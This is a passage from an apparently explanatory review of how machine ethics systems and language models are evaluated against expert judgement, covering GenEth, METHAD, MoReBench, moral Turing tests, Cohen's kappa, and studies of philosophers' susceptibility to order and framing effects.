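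The gap between the two figures shows why it matters that GenEth's score combines old and new questions. If Meier and colleagues had mixed training and test cases in the same proportions as Anderson and Anderson, METHAD's score would have been about 85 per cent (0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 75), close to GenEth's 88. The 75 per cent figure is the relevant one for a hospital, because its future patients won't be in the training set. But with only 69 cases, the true figure for similar cases could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

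The errors were also uneven. When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, as when Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, METHAD's outputs were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high, so it favoured treating them against their will much too strongly. Many of the training cases paired a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and the program had trouble learning that a patient's refusal can override these benefits. Meier and colleagues reduced the problem by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive. This is sensible engineering, but builders who use a set of cases to find and repair a fault need different cases to check the repair.

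Scoring outputs against a threshold of 0.5 can hide large errors and exaggerate small ones. In an example from Meier and colleagues, an output of 0.45 counts as a mistake when the correct answer is 0.6, but an output of 0.55 counts as a success when the correct answer is 1.0. They therefore also report the average distance between the outputs and the correct answers, which was 0.11 in training and 0.23 in the test.

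### The same people on both sides

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, distinguish between the source of a machine's ethics and the evaluation of its decisions. If the same experts supply both, the test is circular. It can show whether the machine has learned what they taught it, but it can't detect their mistakes, which will appear in both the machine's answers and the answer key.

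Testing on new cases doesn't solve this. METHAD's test cases were new to the program, but the institute's ethicists had supplied some of the answers for both training and testing, and ethicists on the team had advised on which concepts the network should contain and how to connect them. If an ethicist gave too little weight to teenagers' wishes, for instance, the program would learn that bias from the training cases and then be marked correct for repeating it in the test cases.

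Bringing in outside ethicists helps less if they belong to the same school of thought. METHAD follows the principles of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which, as Meier and colleagues note, many authors consider the most influential approach in bioethics. Textbook authors who reason from these principles are likely to agree with a program built on them, perhaps more than a feminist ethicist or someone who reasons by comparing cases would. GenEth's four outside ethicists improve on a test with only Ethicist 1, but how much depends on how differently they were trained.

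Some circularity may be acceptable, depending on the claim. If a hospital wants a program that answers as its own ethics committee would, the committee is the right source of verdicts for both training and testing. But if the builders claim that the program gives *good* advice, they need to test it against the verdicts of someone who could have disagreed with the committee.

### Agreement beyond chance

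GenEth's 88 per cent and METHAD's 75 per cent are both raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which machine and expert give the same answer. Raw agreement can be high for uninteresting reasons. Suppose a care robot and an expert each judge whether 100 proposed actions are permissible:

| | Expert says permissible | Expert says impermissible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine says permissible | 80 | 8 | 88 |
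| Machine says impermissible | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The machine and expert verdicts match on 84 of 100 cases, so raw agreement is 0.84. But 88 per cent of the verdicts in each set are "permissible", so the two sets would often match by chance. The probability that both verdicts on a case would be "permissible" by chance is 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744, and the probability that both would be "impermissible" is 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.7888.

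Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the machine has filled:

κ = (0.84 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.0512 / 0.2112 ≈ 0.24.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. This machine's agreement with the expert is therefore only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, even though its raw agreement is 84 per cent. A machine that labelled every action "permissible" would have a higher raw agreement of 88 per cent, but its kappa would be 0 and it would approve all 12 of the actions that the expert forbids.

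For METHAD, the same raw score could correspond to quite different values of kappa. If half of the program's verdicts and half of the correct answers were for treatment, 75 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.5. If 80 per cent of each were for treatment, chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa would be only about 0.22.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases, so builders can't easily compare kappas from different test sets. If the expert and the machine in the table had each called half of the actions permissible and still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. Kappa also treats the two kinds of mistake alike. On a ward, the eight actions that the machine wrongly permits might include giving medicine by force, while the eight that it wrongly forbids might only be polite reminders. The whole table is more informative than any single number and takes up little space.

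### The human ceiling

Even a machine that makes no mistakes can't agree completely with experts who disagree among themselves. Suppose three nurses judge whether a robot may come back after a refusal, and they divide two to one on every case. A machine that always gives the majority's answer matches two of the three verdicts each time, so on average it agrees with each nurse on two thirds of the cases.

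No machine could do better, because the only alternative on any case is to match one nurse instead of two. The human ceiling is the highest agreement with the experts that a machine can reach, given how much they disagree with one another. A builder who didn't know about this ceiling might see a score of 67 per cent and keep trying to raise it. The machine in this example agrees with the nurses more than they agree with one another, since on average two nurses give the same verdict on only a third of the cases.

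The average can also hide differences between the nurses. If one nurse is always in the majority and the other two take turns dissenting, the machine agrees with her every time and with each of the others half the time. As with the divided public, scoring against the majority verdict would give the machine 100 per cent, so builders should report which score they used and how much the experts agreed.

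On each of the 28 questions, a majority of the five ethicists agreed with GenEth, so no other set of answers could have matched more than 123 of their 140 verdicts. GenEth's 88 per cent was therefore the highest possible score, and the missing 12 per cent comes from disagreement among the ethicists. Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the result by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. This might well raise the score, but it would do so by making the ethicists agree more with one another, without any change to the machine.

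The majorities are weaker than they look because they include Ethicist 1, the project's own ethicist. The four outside ethicists gave 17 answers that differed from the system's, spread over 11 questions, with never more than two on the same question, so six questions must have had two dissenters and five must have had one. On those six, the outside ethicists split evenly, and the system's answer had a majority only because Ethicist 1 agreed with it. Anderson and Anderson regard the results as showing a consensus on all 28 questions, but a majority of the outside ethicists supported the system on only 22.

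That is still a respectable result. Excluding Ethicist 1, the outsiders agreed with the system on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent, and the system again did as well as their disagreements with one another allowed. But this doesn't show whether it would do as well against a panel whose members disagreed less.

### Who counts as a domain expert

Some builders ask experts to review a machine's rules instead of its verdicts. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme in a rehabilitation centre. Each rule states what the robot should do by default and then lists exceptions. The researchers report that domain experts validated the rules.

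The four experts were all academics in areas related to computer science. Between them they had expertise in logic, formal verification and software engineering, and they also worked on the ethical implications of autonomous systems. De Sanctis and colleagues chose them by convenience sampling (recruiting people who are easy to reach) and looked for people who knew about ethics-based systems and SLEEC rules. All four had published research on SLEEC-based approaches.

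The four reviewers were well qualified to notice ambiguous or conflicting rules, and they made useful suggestions. One proposed a new rule for patients who complain during exercise. Another pointed out that a request for a patient's data involves two people, and a principle may apply to only one of them. But none of the four was recruited as a domain expert, if that means someone with professional experience of the field where the robot will work, which is the care of people with diabetes. Their field was the design of such systems, and they belonged to the school whose method they were reviewing.

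One of the rules shows what a nurse or physiotherapist might have added. If a patient does fewer repetitions of an exercise than expected, the robot encourages the patient to finish. If it has already done this, it asks what the patient would like to do. If the exercise has caused physical problems, it suspends the session and calls a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that the robot checks for physical problems only after trying encouragement, to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and that other parts of its software should deal with severe problems. This order may be reasonable, but exercise can cause low blood sugar in some people with diabetes, and someone who treats them could judge much better than a logician whether encouragement should come first.

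The researchers interviewed the experts one-to-one but revised the rules as they went along, so later experts reviewed a version that earlier ones had shaped. De Sanctis and colleagues note that the last expert suggested only minor adjustments. That could mean that the rules had become good, or that the three earlier experts had already removed whatever people in their field tend to object to.

The experts also disagreed about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. The researchers had linked it to the principle of autonomy. One expert argued that the rule reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, while two others thought it preserves autonomy. The researchers adopted the first expert's view. The argument may have persuaded them, and a good argument should sometimes outweigh a majority. But the final rules then reflect the researchers'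 judgement about which expert was right. De Sanctis and colleagues published the interview transcripts and the history of the revisions, so readers can check that judgement.

They also ran 750 simulated situations, and the robot's control software chose the expected action in every one. The expected actions came from the rules rather than from the experts, so the result verifies that the software followed its rules in those situations. If the rules were wrong to have the robot encourage a patient with low blood sugar, this test would not have detected the mistake.

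## Language models judged by expert rubrics and blind comparison

GenEth chooses between two actions and METHAD produces a number, so engineers can check either against an ethicist's answer. A language model gives a much longer reply. If a nurse asks one what to do about a patient who keeps refusing tablets, it may suggest waiting an hour, explain why the patient's wishes count and recommend calling a doctor if she refuses again. A single correct verdict is a poor standard for judging such a reply, because good replies can recommend different things and replies that all recommend waiting can differ greatly in quality. One might also suggest crushing the tablet into the patient's yoghurt, for example.

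*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as labels from crowdworkers or experts. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched a reference.

Snoswell and colleagues would reverse these priorities. Like LaCroix and Luccioni, they object to scoring models against a supposed moral ground truth, except in extreme cases. They would expect a model to do what people in a divided society expect of one another, which is to reach verdicts within an acceptable range, give adequate reasons for them, treat similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes.

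Someone still has to judge whether the replies meet these standards. Experts can write down beforehand what a good reply must contain, or judges can compare replies from models and people without knowing who wrote which.

### Criteria written by ethicists

*MoReBench* (2025) uses expert rubrics, with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria for marking the model's replies. In 59 per cent of the scenarios, the model advises a person, such as someone whose friend has kindly cooked them an unappealing meal. In the rest, the model itself decides how to act, for example as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

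The researchers recruited 53 people for their expertise in moral philosophy, not for domain expertise. Nearly two thirds had doctorates, and the others had relevant professional experience. Most (83 per cent) came from the United States, Britain or Canada.

For each scenario, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria, each covering a single point that a grader could mark as met or unmet. The expert weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert could then edit or add to the list before the research team reviewed it. This catches omissions, but the two experts weren't independent judges, because the second started from the first one's draft.

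Suppose an ethicist writes four criteria for the nurse's question. A reply should note that the patient is competent (+3), suggest asking why she refuses (+2) and mention the risk of missing doses (+2), and it should not suggest hiding the tablet in food (−3). A reply earns the points for a positive criterion by doing what it describes, and for a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. A reply that only notes the patient's competence earns 3 + 3 = 6 of the 10 possible points, or 60 out of 100. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but recommends hiding the tablet earns 7, or 70 out of 100.

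The worse advice gets the higher score because good points can make up for a forbidden suggestion. Based on the published distribution of weights, the criteria for an average *MoReBench* scenario have a total weight of about 52, so a single critically detrimental suggestion lowers a reply's score by only about 6 points out of 100. A hospital that used such a rubric would probably want some criteria to work as vetoes.

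People can't easily mark this many criteria for every new model, so another language model does the marking. To check how well models mark, the researchers first had two experts independently mark replies to 100 scenarios. The experts agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. The researchers then scored possible graders against one expert's marks, using a measure that penalises both missing a criterion that a reply meets and crediting one that it doesn't. GPT-5 scored highest, with 77.5 out of 100, but the researchers chose GPT-oss-120b, which scored 76.3 and cost $1.91 to run instead of $156.12. GPT-oss-120b was also one of the 14 models under test, so it marked its own replies. It didn't obviously favour them, since the smaller GPT-oss-20b did better in every category.

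The researchers also checked whether the rubrics favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote a high-quality argument for one conclusion and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few cases, a bias of several percentage points might go unnoticed, but the result is still decent evidence that a rubric can reward good reasoning whichever verdict it supports.

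High-quality arguments by experts got only a little over half marks. The experts wrote about 500 words each, and few people can cover more than 20 separate points in that space. The rubrics therefore measure coverage as well as quality.

### What the MoReBench scores measured

The main scores are for the models' thinking traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its final reply. For each category, this table gives the percentage of criteria that a trace satisfied:

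| Model | Identifying considerations | Clear process | Logical process | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

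The models did much better at avoiding harmful advice than at anything else, but a reasoning trace can meet a negative criterion by not mentioning the subject. They did worst on logical process, or explaining how competing considerations bear on one another.

Users read the final reply rather than the traces, and scores for the two were only loosely related across the models. Claude Opus 4.1's low score for helpfulness partly reflects traces in which it planned "a balanced analysis" without working out the steps, which the final reply may have supplied. The researchers generally had only summaries of the traces for closed models such as GPT-5, so comparisons with open models are rough.

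The largest model did not get the highest overall score in any of the five model families, perhaps because smaller models spell out more of their reasoning. The researchers therefore calculated a second score that adjusts for length, multiplying the first score by 1,000 and dividing it by the average response length in characters. A model that scores 60 with 3,000 characters drops to 20, while one that scores 30 with 1,000 characters stays at 30. The largest model came first in four of the five families on this measure. It is hard to say which ranking is fairer, because a nurse in a hurry wants less detail than an ethics committee.

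The models date from 2025, so their scores are out of date, but one finding may still hold. Their *MoReBench* scores correlated only weakly with their scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22. However, 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

The researchers also tested how well models reason within a named moral theory, using 150 further scenarios with their own rubrics. On average, the models satisfied 66 per cent of the criteria for Kantian ethics, 65 per cent for utilitarianism and 58 per cent for virtue ethics. A hospital that tells a model to follow a particular moral theory therefore can't assume that the model will apply every theory equally well.

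### Finding the morally relevant facts

Written dilemmas usually make it clear what matters. They leave out background details, use words such as "steal" or "lie", and end with a question that makes the conflict plain. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) call this pre-highlighting in *Discerning What Matters*. "A competent patient refuses her medicine. Should the robot respect her choice?" is a pre-highlighted case. A robot on the ward would first perceive something like a loud television, an untouched lunch, tablets in an unfamiliar colour and a patient shaking her head.

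Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much this help matters. In the first, six language models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 dilemmas from published datasets. Each respondent listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified further information that would be useful. Another 590 members of the public then compared pairs of responses on each of these five tasks.

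From the comparisons, the researchers estimated a skill level β for each model, with the lay responses set at 0. The chance that a rater prefers the model's response to the lay one is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

For identifying the relevant features, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33, which means raters preferred it about 58 per cent of the time. Four of the six models did significantly better than the lay responses on this task, and none did significantly worse on any task.

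The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases, which the models couldn't have seen in training, written without the morally loaded language. This time three models did significantly worse than the lay responses at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of −0.35, which means raters preferred it about 41 per cent of the time. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat were about 45 and 47 per cent. The other three models were roughly level with the lay responses. No model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, which suggests that the difficulty lay in noticing the relevant features.

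For each case, the researchers picked the best of several lay responses but used each model's first response, so a model that lost may still have done better than a typical person. The two experiments had different lay writers and different raters, who lived mostly in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. Pre-highlighting may therefore not explain the whole reversal.

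In the published version of 2026, Kilov and colleagues disclose that they had GPT-4o rewrite the new cases to remove the loaded language. GPT-4o was one of the three models that performed about as well as the public, and it may have had an advantage on cases in its own wording. The preprint lists adding irrelevant details as a deliberate step, but the published list of steps omits it, so it is unclear how much distracting material the cases contained.

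In the second experiment, 12 professional moral philosophers also responded to the cases, and the researchers again used the best response for each. Raters didn't judge the philosophers' responses significantly better than the public's on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may be no better at these tasks, or lay raters may not recognise or value what philosophers do better. Only raters trained in ethics could help to separate these explanations.

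The raters weren't in close agreement either. On average, about 73 per cent of them chose the more popular response in a pair. If eight raters chose by tossing coins, the figure would still be about 64 per cent on average, because one side usually gets more than half by luck.

### The moral Turing test

The idea of comparing machines with people in this way predates language models. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine about morality and tries to tell them apart. In a comparative version, the machine passes if judges don't find it less moral than the person. Unlike the test of GenEth, neither version requires the machine to agree with an ethicist.

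Arnold and Scheutz objected in 2016 that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's morality. A machine might pass by deceiving the judges, or by reasoning badly in a convincingly human way. Matching people could also be too low a standard for a machine capable of doing better. They wanted designers to instead verify how a machine reaches its decisions. That would be ideal, but it is hard with a language model because its builders didn't write its reasoning as rules that anyone can inspect.

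Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions of the test with GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 American adults read ten pairs of passages explaining whether and why an act was wrong. Without knowing the sources, they rated GPT-4's passages above the human ones on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When they were then asked which passages came from a computer, they did better than chance. GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good to be human.

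The Neuroscience News headline *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* goes further than this. Undergraduates wrote the human passages, so the experiment compared GPT-4 with students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style. The two explanations are compatible, since a student writing a short answer for a study would probably write less polished prose than a model trained to please its readers. A blind test hides the source of a passage but not its style, and something in the passages evidently let participants identify the computer.

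*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 raters found the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Scientific American reports that the raters were recruited online.

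Bad prose is a less likely explanation here, because Appiah writes for a living. But the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o agrees with an expert, because raters could prefer its answer whether or not it gives the same advice. If Appiah tells a reader to confess to a friend, for example, most raters might prefer GPT-4o because it advises keeping quiet, or because it also recommends confessing but explains the advice in a way they like better.

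When lay people do the rating, the standard is folk morality, even if a philosopher wrote some of the advice. The ratings measure how convincing the advice seems to people like the raters. This is useful to know because people ignore advice they don't trust. But persuasiveness also makes bad advice more dangerous, for example when it recommends the wrong dose on a hospital ward. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, asks whether people who find a model's reasoning superior may be readier to accept harmful guidance from it.

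Experts can judge the answers instead, as the five ethicists who graded Truth-Teller did. Snoswell and colleagues' survey includes a 2024 study by Balas and colleagues, in which an expert panel evaluated GPT-4 on eight cases in medical ethics. Their evaluation comes much closer to what a hospital needs to know, but eight cases can't cover much of clinical practice, and GPT-4 has long been out of date.

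### Performance and competence

A newer model might get excellent marks from expert judges and still handle the next case badly. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, address this in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them *because of* the morally relevant considerations. Competence is hard to test partly because a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any, which they call the facsimile problem, and partly because the right answer can depend on many details at once, some moral and some not.

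A good rating for a single reply is evidence of performance. To test for competence, an evaluator could change one detail at a time. The advice should change if the nurse's patient is confused instead of clear-headed, but not if the television is on instead of off. A model that had only learned what good answers about refused medicine usually look like might fail one of these checks. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, with confirmatory ones. UAB, a co-author's university, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision that requires this evidence first.

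Opinions about current models differ. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* judges that the models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and suggests that doubters put any moral problem to the best available one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models' failures count against attributing robust moral competence to them, even if their outputs can look appropriate or persuasive. Both could be right. Trying a few questions tests face validity, and a model can answer a curious reader's questions very well but be unreliable when someone rewords them.

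### One name for a changing model

Engineers who validated GenEth could assume the program would be the same a year later, but language models often change after release. Dennis and colleagues point out that a company may update a model's weights, safety training, default settings or hidden instructions, or connect it to a search tool, without changing its name. Two teams that report results under the same model name a few weeks apart may therefore have tested different systems.

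They recommend recording the model version, date and full configuration of every test, including the instructions and settings. If a company doesn't offer a fixed version, researchers can store the model's outputs, repeat the test later and report how far the results have changed.

An overall score isn't enough to measure drift. Suppose a model agrees with a panel of nurses on 80 of 100 cases in March and on 85 in June. It may have corrected 15 earlier mistakes and made 10 new ones, so 25 answers changed but the score rose by only five. A hospital would want to see those 10 cases before accepting the update, especially if any of them involved forcing or hiding medicine.

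Some of the 25 changes may also be unrelated to the update, because the same model can answer the same question differently on the same day. Kilov and colleagues collected five responses from each model to each case and used only the first, because they found the five largely similar. But the average similarity in meaning ranged from 0.58 for one model to 0.82 for another, on a scale where 1 means very similar. An evaluator should therefore repeat each test several times on each date to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for drift.

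If a language model marks the replies, the grader can change as well. *MoReBench* uses GPT-oss-120b because of its price. The model's weights are also public, so others can keep a copy and mark future models with the same grader.

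## Studies of how far experts agree and how stable their judgements are

An evaluator can save a grading model and rerun it later, but can't do that with a panel of ethicists, so builders who use expert judgement as their standard have to trust that it is stable. Ethicists may give different verdicts on the same case (low inter-rater agreement). A single ethicist may change their answer over time or give verdicts that are inconsistent with one another. An irrelevant factor, such as a question's wording, may also bias all the experts in the same direction. This last fault is the hardest to notice, because experts who share it will agree with one another.

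### Agreement among ethicists

GenEth's four outside ethicists, who were unanimous on 17 of the 28 questions and divided three to one on five and evenly on six, provide a rough estimate of how often ethicists agree about practical cases. Four people form six pairs. All six pairs agree when the four are unanimous, three agree when they divide three to one, and two agree when they divide evenly. Over the whole test, the share of pairs that agreed was

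(17 × 6 + 5 × 3 + 6 × 2) / (28 × 6) ≈ 0.77.

Philosophers are more divided about principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, about this doctrine, and about 60 per cent endorsed it. Two philosophers picked at random would therefore take the same side with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 0.50 if each tossed a coin.

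Experts who disagree about principles can still agree about cases. A philosopher who cares most about consequences and one who cares most about duties can both think that a driver should stop at a red light. Experts might therefore agree about ordinary cases even though they disagree about principles and dilemmas.

### A yellow light on the way to school

In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) surveyed philosophers about ordinary driving. They recruited people with at least a master's degree in philosophy through a mailing list and North American philosophy departments. They had 274 participants after excluding 32 who gave the same rating throughout.

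Each participant read two short stories. In one, a parent rushing a child to school comes to a yellow light. The researchers varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether the parent stopped or sped up, and whether the child arrived on time or missed school after a minor accident. In the other story, a son drives his mother's cat to the animal hospital and either obeys or ignores a stop sign. Participants rated what the driver did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

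The driver's character, conduct and outcome all affected the ratings. In the school story, a caring parent who stopped averaged about 7.8, and an abusive parent who sped up averaged about 2.9. The researchers also sorted participants into virtue ethicists, deontologists (who emphasise duties and rules) and utilitarians, and found no significant difference in how much weight the groups gave to each factor. In AlphaGalileo's press release *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions*, the study's corresponding author, Veljko Dubljević, says the philosophers "all reached the same conclusions", whatever their school of thought.

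Pflanzer and colleagues report more variation within the three groups than between them, so the groups' similar averages don't show that philosophers agree. In their analysis of the school story, the version philosophers read and the group they belonged to together explained about 49 per cent of the variation in ratings. The other 51 per cent was variation among philosophers of the same group who had read the same version. Judging from the published standard errors, these ratings had a standard deviation of roughly two points, which is a lot on a ten-point scale.

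In the cat story, version and group explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in ratings. The researchers suspect that the story didn't convey the intended differences, and they dropped it from further tests of their hypotheses. Dropping it was reasonable for testing their theory of moral judgement, but the story is still evidence about whether philosophers converge on everyday cases, and their ratings of it followed no clear pattern.

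The sorting is also questionable. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that various things matter morally, and a computer then divided them into three clusters. The 159 people in the "virtue ethics" cluster agreed more strongly than the "utilitarians" that happiness and suffering matter (5.93 against 5.53), and more strongly than the "deontologists" that rules and duties matter (5.47 against 5.15). Many of them may have thought that everything matters. If so, the clusters don't represent three opposed schools, and it is less surprising that their members judged the driver similarly.

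The study therefore doesn't show whether ordinary cases produce more agreement than dilemmas. To find out, researchers would have to give the same experts both kinds of case and report how often they agree on each. A builder can still use the results for coarse comparisons, since the philosophers on average clearly preferred the parent who stopped, but the results don't show that any one philosopher's rating would be a good standard for a car.

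### Changing the order

Research on irrelevant influences has mostly used variants of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. Most people think pushing the person is worse than diverting the boxcar.

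Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases in different orders. The cases involved trolley problems, harming versus failing to help, and moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more blameworthy than one who gets home safely. The order affected all three groups' judgements by similar amounts.

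Their 2015 experiment gave philosophers a better chance to show any expertise. They compared the 497 philosophers with 921 academics who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to answer as the other half. Some participants judged Drop, in which a lever drops the victim onto the track, instead of Push.

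Each participant rated the two cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Across all participants, Switch got an average of 3.2 when it came first but 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The effects were smaller for Drop (0.31) and Push (0.18). Order consequently affected how many people rated the two cases as equally bad:

| Participants and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
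|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specialising in ethics, both pairs | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, both pairs | 42% | 52% |

The effect looks largest for the ethics specialists, but this comparison included only 99 of them, and their difference from other philosophers wasn't statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that expertise protects against the effect. Familiarity with the trolley problem, reflection and a self-reported stable opinion didn't detectably reduce it either.

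We can use these experiments to estimate the minimum share of philosophers whose answers depended on the order they saw, even though no philosopher was asked the same question on two days, as Boerstler and colleagues' participants were. The specialists were randomly assigned to an order, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects. If 26 per cent give an answer in one order and 56 per cent give it in the other, then, allowing for sampling error, at least 30 per cent would have answered differently had they seen the other order. The true share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

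According to *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), order affects only judgements of actions that people normally find acceptable, and only when the previous case involved an action they found unacceptable. The large effect for Switch fits this rule, but the small effect for Push suggests that the rule has exceptions. A builder's question about whether a robot may ask a patient again to take her medicine could therefore get harsher answers if it comes right after one about forcing her to take it.

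### Changing the words

The 2015 experiment also tested the effect of wording. Some participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many would die. A second scenario, about a nuclear meltdown, worked in the same way.

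In the first scenario they saw, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned people "saved", and 79 per cent chose it when the options mentioned people who would "die". For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. By the same reasoning as before, at least 47 per cent of the philosophers would have answered differently under the other wording.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people take the two wordings to mean different things, reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". It could then be rational to prefer the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have the same effect in the second scenario people see, but answers to that scenario were closer to an even split. They also think that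 experts on framing effects would know the numbers were meant to be exact. They concede that there may be other ways to interpret the answers as rational.

The evidence is mixed on whether experts' principles are steady. If they were, builders could perhaps ask for those principles and ignore experts' verdicts on cases. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, a blog post on the first experiment, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, but only 46 per cent after seeing Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases also varied, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. He thinks many philosophers had chosen a principle to justify verdicts that depended partly on the order of the cases.

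A commenter on the post objected that some philosophers think ethics should work by adjusting principles to fit judgements about cases. Schwitzgebel answered that this doesn't help if the judgements depend on something the philosophers wouldn't accept as a reason. His reply seems right, but the effect of order on principles didn't reappear in 2015, when 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second. The second experiment differed from the first in several ways, so it doesn't refute it, but the effect of order on verdicts has much better support than the effect on principles.

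### A small advantage for experts

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, looked for a wider range of biases by giving moral philosophers and lay people five scenarios, each designed around a different bias. In one, Carl can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", and others rated a version of the claim that ended with the fisherman being killed.

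This wording significantly affected lay people but not philosophers. Only one scenario, modelled on the disease problem, had a statistically significant effect on the philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that moral philosophers have an advantage in some cases.

The evidence for this advantage is weak. Across all five scenarios, the difference between philosophers and lay people wasn't significant, and an effect can be significant in one group but not in another even when the groups don't differ significantly. The researchers also acknowledge that the shark result would no longer be significant if they corrected for testing several effects. They expect it to hold up in further research, and it may, but one result like this is little evidence against the earlier experiments.

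Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers judged an act differently depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect of this kind in either philosophers or laypeople, and think it probably doesn't exist.

They call their results "cold comfort" for anyone who defends philosophers' intuitions in general, because nobody can tell by reflection alone which biases experts avoid. Builders are in a better position because they don't need a general defence and can test their own panel for the influences likely to matter. For example, they can ask half of the nurses about a patient who "refuses" a pill and the other half about one who "would rather not take" it.

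### Infantry officers and simulated soldiers

Military modellers have relied on experts for longer. Goerger noted in *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations* that validators often chose experts partly for their availability, and that training them was neither required nor routine. He and two colleagues then tested how well such experts perform.

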